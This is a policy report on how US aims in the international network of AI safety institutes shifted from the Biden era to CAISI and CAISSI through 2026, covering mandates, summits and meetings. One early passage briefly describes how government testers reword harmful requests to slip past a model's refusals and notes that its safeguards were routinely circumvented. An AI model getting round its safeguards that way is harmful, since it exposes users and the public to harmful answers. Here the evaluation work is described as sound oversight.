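# The United States and the international network of AI safety institutes since 2025

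## How the network began and what the United States wanted from it

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union whose technical agencies work together on ways to test the most capable AI systems. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Under President Joe Biden, the United States announced the network, hosted its first meeting and served as its first chair. Donald Trump took office two months after that meeting, and it is unclear whether the United States still wants the same things from the network.

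### What a safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a public research body that gives a government its own technical experts, so that officials do not have to rely on companies' claims about what their AI can do. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The US Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) to support duties that Biden had given the department in an executive order the month before, as Nextgov reported in *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency.

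Shortly before the launch, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the institutes in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which Microsoft helped to fund. The institutes do research, test models in cooperation with the companies that build them, and write guidance for industry and government. They were small. The more established ones had 20 to 30 staff, and budgets were around $10 million a year, though Britain's was about £50 million. Almost none had legal power over companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, let US AISI test their models under voluntary agreements. Only the European Union's member, the EU AI Office, was also a regulator.

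The institutes' main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In November 2024, US AISI and its British counterpart (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) reported on an evaluation they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tested the safeguards that should make it refuse harmful requests. To test safeguards, testers typically send the model harmful requests, reword them to try to get past its refusals, and count how often it gives a harmful answer. TIME reported that both institutes found the safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". Neither institute had the power to stop Anthropic from selling the model because of this finding.

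CSIS compared what the institutes might become with the US agency that crashes new cars and awards them up to five stars. Crash tests follow a long-settled method that is the same for each new car, but an AI model's score depends on how the testers word the questions, how they mark the answers and how hard they work to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. Before the network's launch, US, British and Singaporean experts led a pilot joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that even small differences in method could affect the results, according to NIST's fact sheet for the launch, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. Two competent institutes can therefore test the same model and publish different numbers, and a reader cannot tell whether the model or the method made the difference. This is the practical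 case for a network, whatever one thinks about the dangers of AI.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The first global summit on AI safety opened at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November 2023. That day, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed on a declaration about the risks of the most advanced AI and the need for governments to work together on them. Over the following months, the United States built ties with other institutes one at a time. It signed a memorandum with Britain in April 2024, opened a dialogue with the EU AI Office, and announced collaborations with Japan, Canada and Singapore.

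The plan for a group came at the second summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the network's founding document, a short text that the UK government published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". This "may include" sharing information about what models can do and what risks they carry, monitoring accidents, and building evaluations and data sets together. They set no deadlines and created no office. All of them, including the United States, said they intended to promote "the development and adoption of international standards".

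Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the same day that the United States would help launch the network and bring the institutes together near San Francisco later in the year. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become members of the network. Kenya, which had not signed, joined after Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed its place in September. China, a party to the Bletchley declaration, neither signed in Seoul nor joined the network.

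### The San Francisco launch

The Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. The members adopted the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), in which they described the network as a forum for technical experts and named four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common best practices for testing, which might include joint tests and the sharing of results from national ones;
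- shared approaches to guidance, for instance on how to interpret a test result;
- inclusion, meaning the sharing of information and tools with countries at every level of development.

The two-day agenda was narrower. The experts worked on synthetic content, risk assessment and the testing of large general-purpose models.

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated. The members worried about its use in fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse material. They published a research agenda that called for studying how robust existing techniques for marking such content are, developing new ones, and building safeguards that keep models from producing harmful content. Governments and foundations pledged "more than $11 million" towards this research.

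| Who pledged | Amount (US dollars) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | 3.8 million | Safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content |
| Knight Foundation | 3 million | Scholarship in line with the research agenda |
| South Korea | 1.8 million a year for four years | Detecting and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
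| Australia | 1.42 million a year | Research on identifying and reducing the risks |
| AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies finance | 1 million | Safeguards in the design, use and evaluation of AI |
| Omidyar Network | 250,000 | Support for the research agenda |

These sums add up to $11.27 million only if one counts a single year of the Korean and Australian money. The American contribution, the largest on that count, was for AI work in countries that receive US aid, and research on synthetic content was only one part of it. The total therefore suggests interest but is a poor measure of what anyone would spend on the agenda.

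In 2024 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes issued the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*. The EU AI Office had coordinated the drafting with Britain, according to the European Commission. The members agreed that a good assessment is actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. "Actionable" means that an assessor can decide in advance how much risk is tolerable, so that a bad result points to a particular countermeasure. "Iterative" means that assessment is repeated at regular intervals before and after a system's release, and "reproducible" means that an outside evaluator can use the documentation to repeat the work and check it. But the members also agreed that each of them would "retain flexibility" to assess risks, and to weigh them against benefits, in its own way.

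The network is not based on a treaty and cannot bind its members. In the mission statement, the members "plan" and "intend" to do things, several times with the qualifier "where appropriate". CSIS noted before the launch that the network made decisions by consensus or by letting members opt in, because nobody had settled on another method. When the members went to San Francisco, they still had to discuss governance and how often to meet. As chair, the United States could convene the members, set the tone and do a large share of the work, but it could not give the other members orders. A member that loses interest can also do less without breaking a commitment.

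### What the Biden administration hoped to gain

American officials gave their reasons in public, so they framed them for allies and companies. One reason was to influence AI rules that did not yet exist. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's May 2024 announcement, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, Raimondo said she wanted the "rules of the road" on AI to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". Claims Journal (2024) reported that in September she spoke of coordinating with "our allies and like-minded partners". She did not name China in either remark, but Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned in a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting against letting the Chinese Communist Party write those rules.

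Another reason was commercial. The two departments' fact sheet said they hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". If each government demands a different proof that a model is safe, developers have to produce them all, and most of the leading developers are American. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, Raimondo argued that the US institute's work would build public trust, which speeds adoption, and would help to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". So the Biden administration also wanted the project to spare American companies heavy regulation. Raimondo wanted to agree on the science with other governments early, so that they would have less reason to adopt different rules.

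In the speech, Raimondo told the delegates that "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released", but later assured them that US AISI was "not a regulator". These positions are hard to maintain together, because a body that relies on voluntary access cannot withhold a certificate from a company that never asks for one. Raimondo did not say who would do the certifying. US AISI's role in national security was clearer. That same week, it began leading a new task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the National Security Agency to test models for risks in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and cyberattack.

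CSIS gave the plainest account of the American self-interest in the network. Its analysts wrote that any safety practices the network agreed on would mainly affect American companies, so the United States should take part and aspire to lead. They pointed to the EU AI Office, which was about to oversee the writing of rules for the largest AI models and might borrow from the network's work. CSIS does not speak for the government, and a company with a stake in the matter sponsored its paper, so the paper is evidence of how Washington's policy circles saw the network rather than of a Commerce Department plan. Its argument does fit what Raimondo said in public.

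### Standards, codes and laws

Much of what has happened since depends on the difference between a standard, a code and a law. A voluntary standard is a technical specification that experts have agreed on and that nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. The international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, had published 33 standards by November 2024, according to *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which runs the committee's secretariat. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company can ignore it without breaking the law, but may lose customers who require it.

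A law binds everyone within its reach. The European Union's AI Act reaches American developers who offer their models in Europe.

The force of a code of practice depends on whether a law stands behind it. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, has a code of conduct for AI developers with no law behind it, so a company that falls short of it risks little beyond embarrassment. The EU's code is backed by the AI Act. Article 56 gave the EU AI Office until 2 May 2025 to develop codes for the developers of the most powerful models, those above a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, on how to identify, assess, manage and report "systemic" risks. No developer has to sign, but one that refuses must find another way to show that it has met its duties under the Act. Standards can acquire similar weight in Europe. If the European Commission requests a standard and it becomes a "harmonised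 standard", a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. An American official can therefore have good reason to care about a European document that no American company has to sign.

### New names

Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before the San Francisco meeting. His campaign had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, but Trump had not said what would become of US AISI, according to Euronews' *AI experts and officials gather to discuss safety amid Trump administration uncertainty* (2024). The institute had little protection because it had no basis in law, which Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had asked Congress to provide that October. Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, nevertheless saw "no reason to believe that we'll be doing a 180" on the institute's work.

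In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (NIST, 2025). In December 2025 the network took its present name and Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members stayed the same. After a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still listed all of them, including the United States.

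The American body has since changed its name again. At the end of September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026). By late November, the body's web page was headed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its work from June 2025 until that autumn appeared under the name CAISI.

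## What US policy documents ask of CAISI abroad

The Trump administration's requests of CAISI abroad are scattered across presidential orders, a statement by the commerce secretary, a White House strategy and a short notice from NIST. Most contain only a sentence or two on the subject. They are good evidence of what officials intended, or at least of what they were willing to put their names to, but poor evidence of what CAISI's staff then did. A government can give an agency an instruction and never fund it, and two officials can follow the same instruction in opposite ways.

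### The orders of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked Biden's AI order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). US AISI had supported duties under Biden's order, but the Commerce Department, not the order, had created it, and it continued under its old name for another four and a half months.

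Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (White House, 2025). He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for this. He also told three of them to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the heads of those agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

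Trump's order did not mention US AISI or the network, and nothing in it concerns other governments or international standards. But under the review, officials could ask whether each body helped the United States stay ahead in AI. They could decide that an institute that looks for dangers in American models slows industry down, or that it helps because it is the place in government where people know how to measure what a Chinese model can do.

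### Lutnick's six tasks

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out CAISI's role abroad. Days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported, citing two sources, that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. According to the article, one of the sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which said the body would keep largely the same responsibilities, including international engagement.

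The final text is the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The word "safety" occurs in it only as part of the institute's old name. CAISI's tasks are to:

- write guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons;
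- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that someone has planted on purpose;
- work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, the intelligence agencies and others on evaluations;
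- represent US interests internationally.

Lutnick said CAISI's international work should "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and that CAISI should work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory "to ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

The position on regulation partly continues Biden-era policy. Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, also wanted to spare American companies heavy rules, but she expected shared science to achieve this, while Lutnick made resisting foreign rules the reason for CAISI to work abroad at all. The network itself is hardly the target, since it cannot regulate anyone.

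"Dominance" is a bigger change. In Seoul in 2024, the United States had said only that it intended to promote international standards. Lutnick wanted those standards to be American, but did not define what that meant. He may have meant that American experts would write most of the text, or that American companies' existing practice would become the norm. On the evening of the announcement, he described CAISI as "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to the Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). That sounds more like attracting companies than outvoting other countries.

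Lutnick's wording gives the United States a reason to take part in the network, though for a narrower purpose than the network's founders had in mind. A government that wants to dominate international standards needs such standards to exist, and it needs its own experts present when others draft them. Lutnick's statement does not use the phrase "America first", a principle that might lead a government to decide that international bodies are a waste of its time.

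He did not mention the network, joint testing or allies. He described other countries as makers of systems that CAISI should examine, as competitors, and as regulators it should resist.

### The Action Plan on international bodies

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. Three advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios for science and technology, David Sacks for AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio for national security. The introduction ties dominance of standards to market share: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The plan therefore calls for the United States to sell its hardware, models, software, applications and standards as one package to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance".

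The passage most relevant to bodies like the network is headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The advisers listed the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecommunications agency) and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, among the bodies that had proposed AI frameworks or strategies. They complained that too many of these efforts called for burdensome regulation, promoted vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas at odds with American values, or were influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. They did not say which criticism applied to which body.

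The list names neither the network nor the European Union. It includes "and others," so the omission doesn't prove that the advisers approved of either. Still, it is a mistake to quote the passage as an attack on the network, and a stretch to quote it as an attack on the EU code of practice. Of the bodies named, the G7 is the one with a well-known code of conduct for AI developers, while the EU document is called a code of practice and has a law behind it. The passage does show a general dislike of international codes that go beyond technical matters, which an American official could easily extend to the EU.

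The plan recommended that the State and Commerce Departments use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches to AI governance that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It did not propose leaving any of the bodies it criticised. It also did not assign this advocacy to CAISI by name, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The section on diplomacy and security named CAISI only in connection with testing models for national security risks and evaluating biological dangers. Elsewhere, the plan asked CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to help collect and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects. The international work it gave CAISI was mostly evaluating other countries' models from within the United States.

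In *Reading between the lines*, analysts at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found the advisers' tone toward allies "somewhat antagonistic" and concluded that the plan treats partners largely as "either potential customers or as obstacles to be brought into compliance". They welcomed the aim of countering China in international bodies. Their criticism fits the plan's pages on export controls well, where the advisers suggested tariffs and other penalties for allies who sell China what American companies may not. It fits other pages less well, since the advisers also supported "like-minded nations working together" on AI, which is nearly Raimondo's phrase, and called cooperation with allies essential for spreading the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

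### NIST's reason for taking part

The network finally appears in a notice that NIST published on 13 February 2026, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The network had just issued a list of evaluation practices its members agreed on. NIST wrote that CAISI takes part to advance "technical AI practices that promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

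Those last words come from the Action Plan, which aimed to advance "international AI governance approaches" with these qualities. NIST changed that phrase to "technical AI practices", a much less ambitious goal that suits a group of testing experts with no authority over governance.

NIST also cited Lutnick's direction to CAISI selectively, including the tasks on security guidelines and voluntary standards but leaving out those on resisting foreign regulation and dominating international standards. It only partly covered the international task at the end of the notice, where it promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests", along with approaches to evaluation that reflect "gold-standard measurement science".

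The Action Plan only partly explains what "American values" have to do with measuring an AI model. Under a heading about free speech and American values, it tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its guidance on managing AI risk. If CAISI's delegates took "American values" in that sense, they would keep such topics out of the network's documents too. "Counter authoritarian influence" is harder to apply inside the network, because China is not a member. It most likely means that methods the ten members agree on might become the usual ones elsewhere before Chinese methods do.

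NIST may have used the White House's language to describe what CAISI's experts try to achieve in the network's discussions, or officials who valued the technical work may have used it to protect that work. The notice does not show which explanation is right. Either way, NIST thought it necessary to justify American membership in these terms, and it did so publicly a year after Trump had ordered the review of everything done under Biden's policy.

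### Dropped, kept and added

Set beside the network's 2024 mission statement, the American texts of 2025 and 2026 keep the technical core and surround it with different aims.

| Subject | Aim in 2024 | US texts of 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | Members build common best practices, perhaps through joint tests | Kept: NIST gives better technical practices as CAISI's reason for taking part |
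| Research on risk | Study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI | Narrowed to "demonstrable risks" to national security |
| Guidance | Shared approaches, for instance to interpreting test results | Partly kept: CAISI writes guidelines and contributes to the network's lists |
| Inclusion | Share tools and information with countries at every level of development | Absent from Lutnick's tasks and NIST's notice; the Action Plan offers American exports |
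| Synthetic content | A main topic of the San Francisco meeting | Absent from Lutnick's tasks and NIST's notice |
| International standards | Promote their development and adoption | Ensure US dominance of them |
| Foreign regulation | Avoid a patchwork of rules by agreeing on the science | Guard against burdensome and unnecessary rules |
| Rival powers | Not among the four priorities | Examine adversaries' models and counter authoritarian influence |

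The contrast arises partly because ten members negotiated the mission statement, so no single country's interests could dominate it, whereas Lutnick was instructing his own agency. A Biden-era instruction to US AISI would probably have mentioned American interests too, as Raimondo did in her public remarks.

It is fairer to compare the American body's earlier and later statements. When US AISI announced its task force on national security risks in November 2024, it proposed to address the "national security and public safety implications" of AI, according to NIST. Lutnick kept national security and dropped public safety. Inclusion also seems to have been dropped as a goal, and not just left out because the documents are of a different type, since the United States pledged aid money at the network's launch and the later texts contain no similar pledge.

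### New purpose or new label?

People disagreed from the first day about how much the renaming meant. Lutnick presented it as a change of direction, complaining that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The Commerce Department called the change a "reform", while the Washington AI Network, which hosted Lutnick's speech that evening, reported that Trump was "closing" the institute.

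Paulo Carvao took a middle position in an opinion piece excerpted by the Harvard Kennedy School. Carvao (2025) thought that the administration had confirmed its commitment to AI standards while moving the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because CAISI would hold systems to national security standards, yet those standards would not limit innovators. Similarly, MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* noted that the word "safety" was gone but took Lutnick to mean that he would stress innovation without abandoning safety. Lutnick's remarks gave some support to this reading. He said that companies wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and added that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

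Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, made the case for continuity. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published on the group's website, quotes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and crediting support from both parties, industry and the public. The group has a motive to say this, because praising a mission as unchanged is a way of asking the government not to change it.

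NIST's later conduct at home largely supports the continuity reading. The national security task force survived, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. CAISI still tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Even in its February 2026 notice, NIST treated the two bodies as one, writing that CAISI founded the network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI had that name. But the notice contains neither the old name nor the word "safety". NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the institute's consortium of outside organisations, which it now wants to focus on "AI innovation and adoption".

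Each side is partly right, because CAISI kept testing American models, though its concerns were narrowed to security, while Lutnick changed the purpose of its international work. The Axios report suggests that this change came late, because its source listed international engagement among the duties that would stay much the same. But Axios did not publish the draft's wording, which may already have included the same instruction about foreign regulation.

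### The texts since the spring of 2026

Trump's next major order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave CAISI no international work. Signed in June 2026, it set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security are in charge. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count, using a classified process for measuring their hacking abilities. NIST's director has an advisory role. The order mentions neither CAISI nor the network, and it uses "America First" to describe the country's cybersecurity effort.

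The order matters for the network because it affects what members can share. They can compare methods only if they can show them to one another. If the most important American tests of hacking ability are classified, CAISI's delegates may know about results they cannot discuss with most of the other members.

On 29 September, Trump ordered US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order did not change the scope of anyone's work. As Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and Kratsios had 60 days to propose a proper definition to Congress. The body's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super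 Intelligence*, lists all six of Lutnick's tasks seventeen months after he announced them, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI should still guard against burdensome foreign regulation, and it should now ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Apart from the vocabulary, the only difference in the international task is that CAISSI works with "NIST staff" instead of the Information Technology Laboratory.

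The people who interpret CAISSI's task have changed more than its wording. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the body six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the body's independence. The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing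 its research. By early December, however, NIST was inviting public comment on a CAISSI draft about evaluating how much AI adds to what people can do.

Formally, CAISI is still a technical unit of NIST with a mandate from the commerce secretary. If these reports are right, it also answers to Kratsios, who signed the Action Plan, with its complaint about international bodies. The mandate's call to represent "U.S. interests" could mean working patiently on testing methods or refusing to endorse a joint text, depending on who instructs the delegates.

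## US conduct at network meetings and AI summits

Delegations, attendance lists and signatures show what officials did, so they are a useful check on the policy documents. But attendance lists don't record what delegates argued for, and hosts often don't publish them.

The network's members have held only one standalone meeting, in San Francisco, and have since met alongside larger events. In Paris and New Delhi these were political AI summits, where leaders give speeches and governments sign declarations. In Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul they were academic conferences on machine learning. The White House led the American delegations to the political summits, while US AISI, and later CAISI, dealt with the network. A country can therefore refuse to sign a summit declaration and still work with the network, though the summit and the network meeting are easy to confuse when they happen in the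 same city in the same week.

| Date | Place | Alongside | US present? | US role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–21 November 2024 | San Francisco | Nothing else | Yes | Co-host and chair |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | Not documented | Chair, but Washington had cancelled US AISI's trip |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | Machine learning conference (ICML) | Yes | Participant; whether it chaired is not documented |
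| Early December 2025 | San Diego | Machine learning conference (NeurIPS) | Yes | Host, through CAISI; Britain became coordinator |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | Not documented | CAISI had planned to take part |
| July 2026 | Seoul | Machine learning conference (ICML) | Not documented | Member; no particular role documented |

The United States certainly attended three of the network's six meetings. It may also have attended the other three. Member governments confirmed that the Paris and Seoul meetings took place but did not say who attended, and for New Delhi there is only an advance announcement. UK AISI's report on the Seoul meeting gave no date for a seventh.

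### Paris, February 2025

The network's first meeting under Trump came three weeks after his inauguration, with the United States still chairing it. The meeting was planned for the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February, to which France had invited around 100 countries. Days before, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation won't include AI Safety Institute staff* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the administration had cancelled trips by Commerce and Homeland Security officials, including US AISI staff. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation. A spokesperson named two other members, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan. Parker was the second-ranking official in the White House's science and technology office, and Krishnan advised the same office on AI.

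Reuters' sources thought the Commerce Department was probably still in transition, and did not see the cancelled trips as a snub to the network. Two facts support their view. US AISI had no director at the time, and Homeland Security, which does not run the institute, also lost its places. The sources also said that American delegates could join the network's discussions in Paris. Still, the White House sent its own technology advisers, so the change of government did not prevent it from choosing who would speak for the country on AI.

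The network's second meeting went ahead. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources confirmed in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* that Australia had attended. It listed the United States as a member but did not say whether an American was there. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, described in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* a joint test in ten languages that the network had run with Singapore as co-leader of its testing work. Parker or Krishnan may have attended the meeting, but if neither did, the United States was absent from a meeting of the network it chaired.

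At the Paris summit, Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and insisted that American AI stay free of ideological bias, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act and GDPR privacy rules cost smaller companies too much to obey. He also warned governments against cheap technology that authoritarian states subsidise and export, apparently meaning China's. Hallam reported no complaint from Vance about testing models, which is what the network does.

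The United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable "for people and the planet". Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed it, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Britain also refused. A spokesman for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

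Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration, but British experts helped lead the network's testing before and after the summit, and Britain became the network's coordinator ten months later. Refusing to sign is therefore weak evidence that a country has lost interest in the network. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, subtitled its analysis, *The Paris Summit*, "Au Revoir, global AI Safety?" That was a reasonable question about the summits, which had begun at Bletchley with a declaration about risk, but a much less obvious one about the network.

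### Vancouver and San Diego

The United States attended the next meeting, held in Vancouver in July 2025, which was the first since Lutnick had renamed the US institute CAISI and told it to resist foreign regulation. Its attendance suggests that the instruction did not mean withdrawing from the network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed every member except Kenya as present and described the gathering as a meeting of the network's directors.

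The United States had a smaller part in the published work than in San Francisco. Australia and Canada led publication of a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, the subject for which the United States had pledged money at the launch. Singapore and Britain published the findings of the network's third joint test, and each led one of its two strands. CAISI may have contributed to either project but led neither publication. It is unclear from the Australian account whether an American chaired the meeting.

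In December 2025 CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego during the NeurIPS conference, together with people from industry and other technical organisations. They discussed automated evaluations, in which software runs a set of tasks on a model and scores the results. According to NIST, CAISI drew on its work with industry and scientists in these discussions, and the members' early consensus reflected many of CAISI's projects.

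Hosting is better evidence of commitment than attending, because it takes staff time and the host has to want the others there. Hosting also gave CAISI some influence over the meeting's subject, automated testing, which suited an agency that wanted to talk about measurement and was about to publish draft guidance on the topic. An administration that merely tolerated the network could have let someone else host.

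### What happened to the chair

At the same meeting, the members confirmed a new name for the network and Britain became Network Coordinator. The United States had chaired the network since its launch, but whether it remained chair after San Diego is unclear. The UK government did not mention the chair when it announced the changes on 9 December, and neither did NIST when it described the San Diego meeting two months later.

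The members had never publicly settled the terms of the chair's post. In NIST's launch fact sheet, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*, US AISI was to be the "inaugural Chair", which suggests that another chair would follow. The fact sheet did not give a term length.

There are three possible explanations: the other members removed the United States, the United States handed its post to Britain, or the post lapsed.

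Removal is the least likely explanation. CSIS had found before the launch that the network worked by consensus or by letting members opt in, which makes it hard to force anyone out of a leadership role. CAISI hosted the meeting at which the members confirmed the change. NIST then defended American participation in February, which would have been odd if the United States had been forced out.

A straightforward handover fits the evidence better, but not perfectly. The UK government wrote that Britain was taking on "a Network Coordinator role as part of the changes", which suggests a new job created by a reorganisation, and its announcement contains nothing about Britain succeeding the United States as chair. The evidence therefore favours the third explanation, that the chair lapsed when the members reorganised the network. It is unclear from either announcement whether CAISI wanted to give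 up the chair or another member proposed the change. CAISI may have had good reasons to give it up, since leading an international body takes work and its new mandate gave it plenty to do at home.

As coordinator, UK AISI promised in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, to lead the work of turning the members' discussions into detailed written guidance. This lets it decide what the other members receive as a first draft. The institute also referred to Britain's role as coordinator "in 2026", so the job may pass to another member after a year, although it did not say so.

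Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* reported in March 2026 that CAISI "still convenes" the network. CAISI had convened the San Diego meeting, but Britain was coordinating the network by the time the article appeared. The statement is therefore not good evidence that the United States kept its leading role.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth global AI summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, with delegates from more than 100 countries. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also lists Ambassador Sergio Gor and two under secretaries, Jacob Helberg from the State Department and William Kimmitt from the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department was back in the delegation after its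 absence from Paris a year earlier, represented by Kimmitt, a political appointee. The White House named nobody from CAISI, though it listed only the most senior delegates.

At the India AI Impact Summit, Michael Kratsios stated the US position: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that "bureaucracies and centralized control" would hold back adoption. The only international forum he criticised by name was the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which he said kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He also said that focusing on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts out developing countries.

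Kratsios did not define "global governance", so it is unclear whether the term covers the network. It does not if it means rules that bind countries from outside, because the network has no power over anyone. But Kratsios also told governments that putting their people first did not mean joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic". A sceptic could apply that phrase to the network, whose members say only what they "plan" and "intend" to do. CAISI evidently did not see the network that way, since three days before the summit opened NIST had published its defence of the network and said that the members' discussions would continue in New Delhi.

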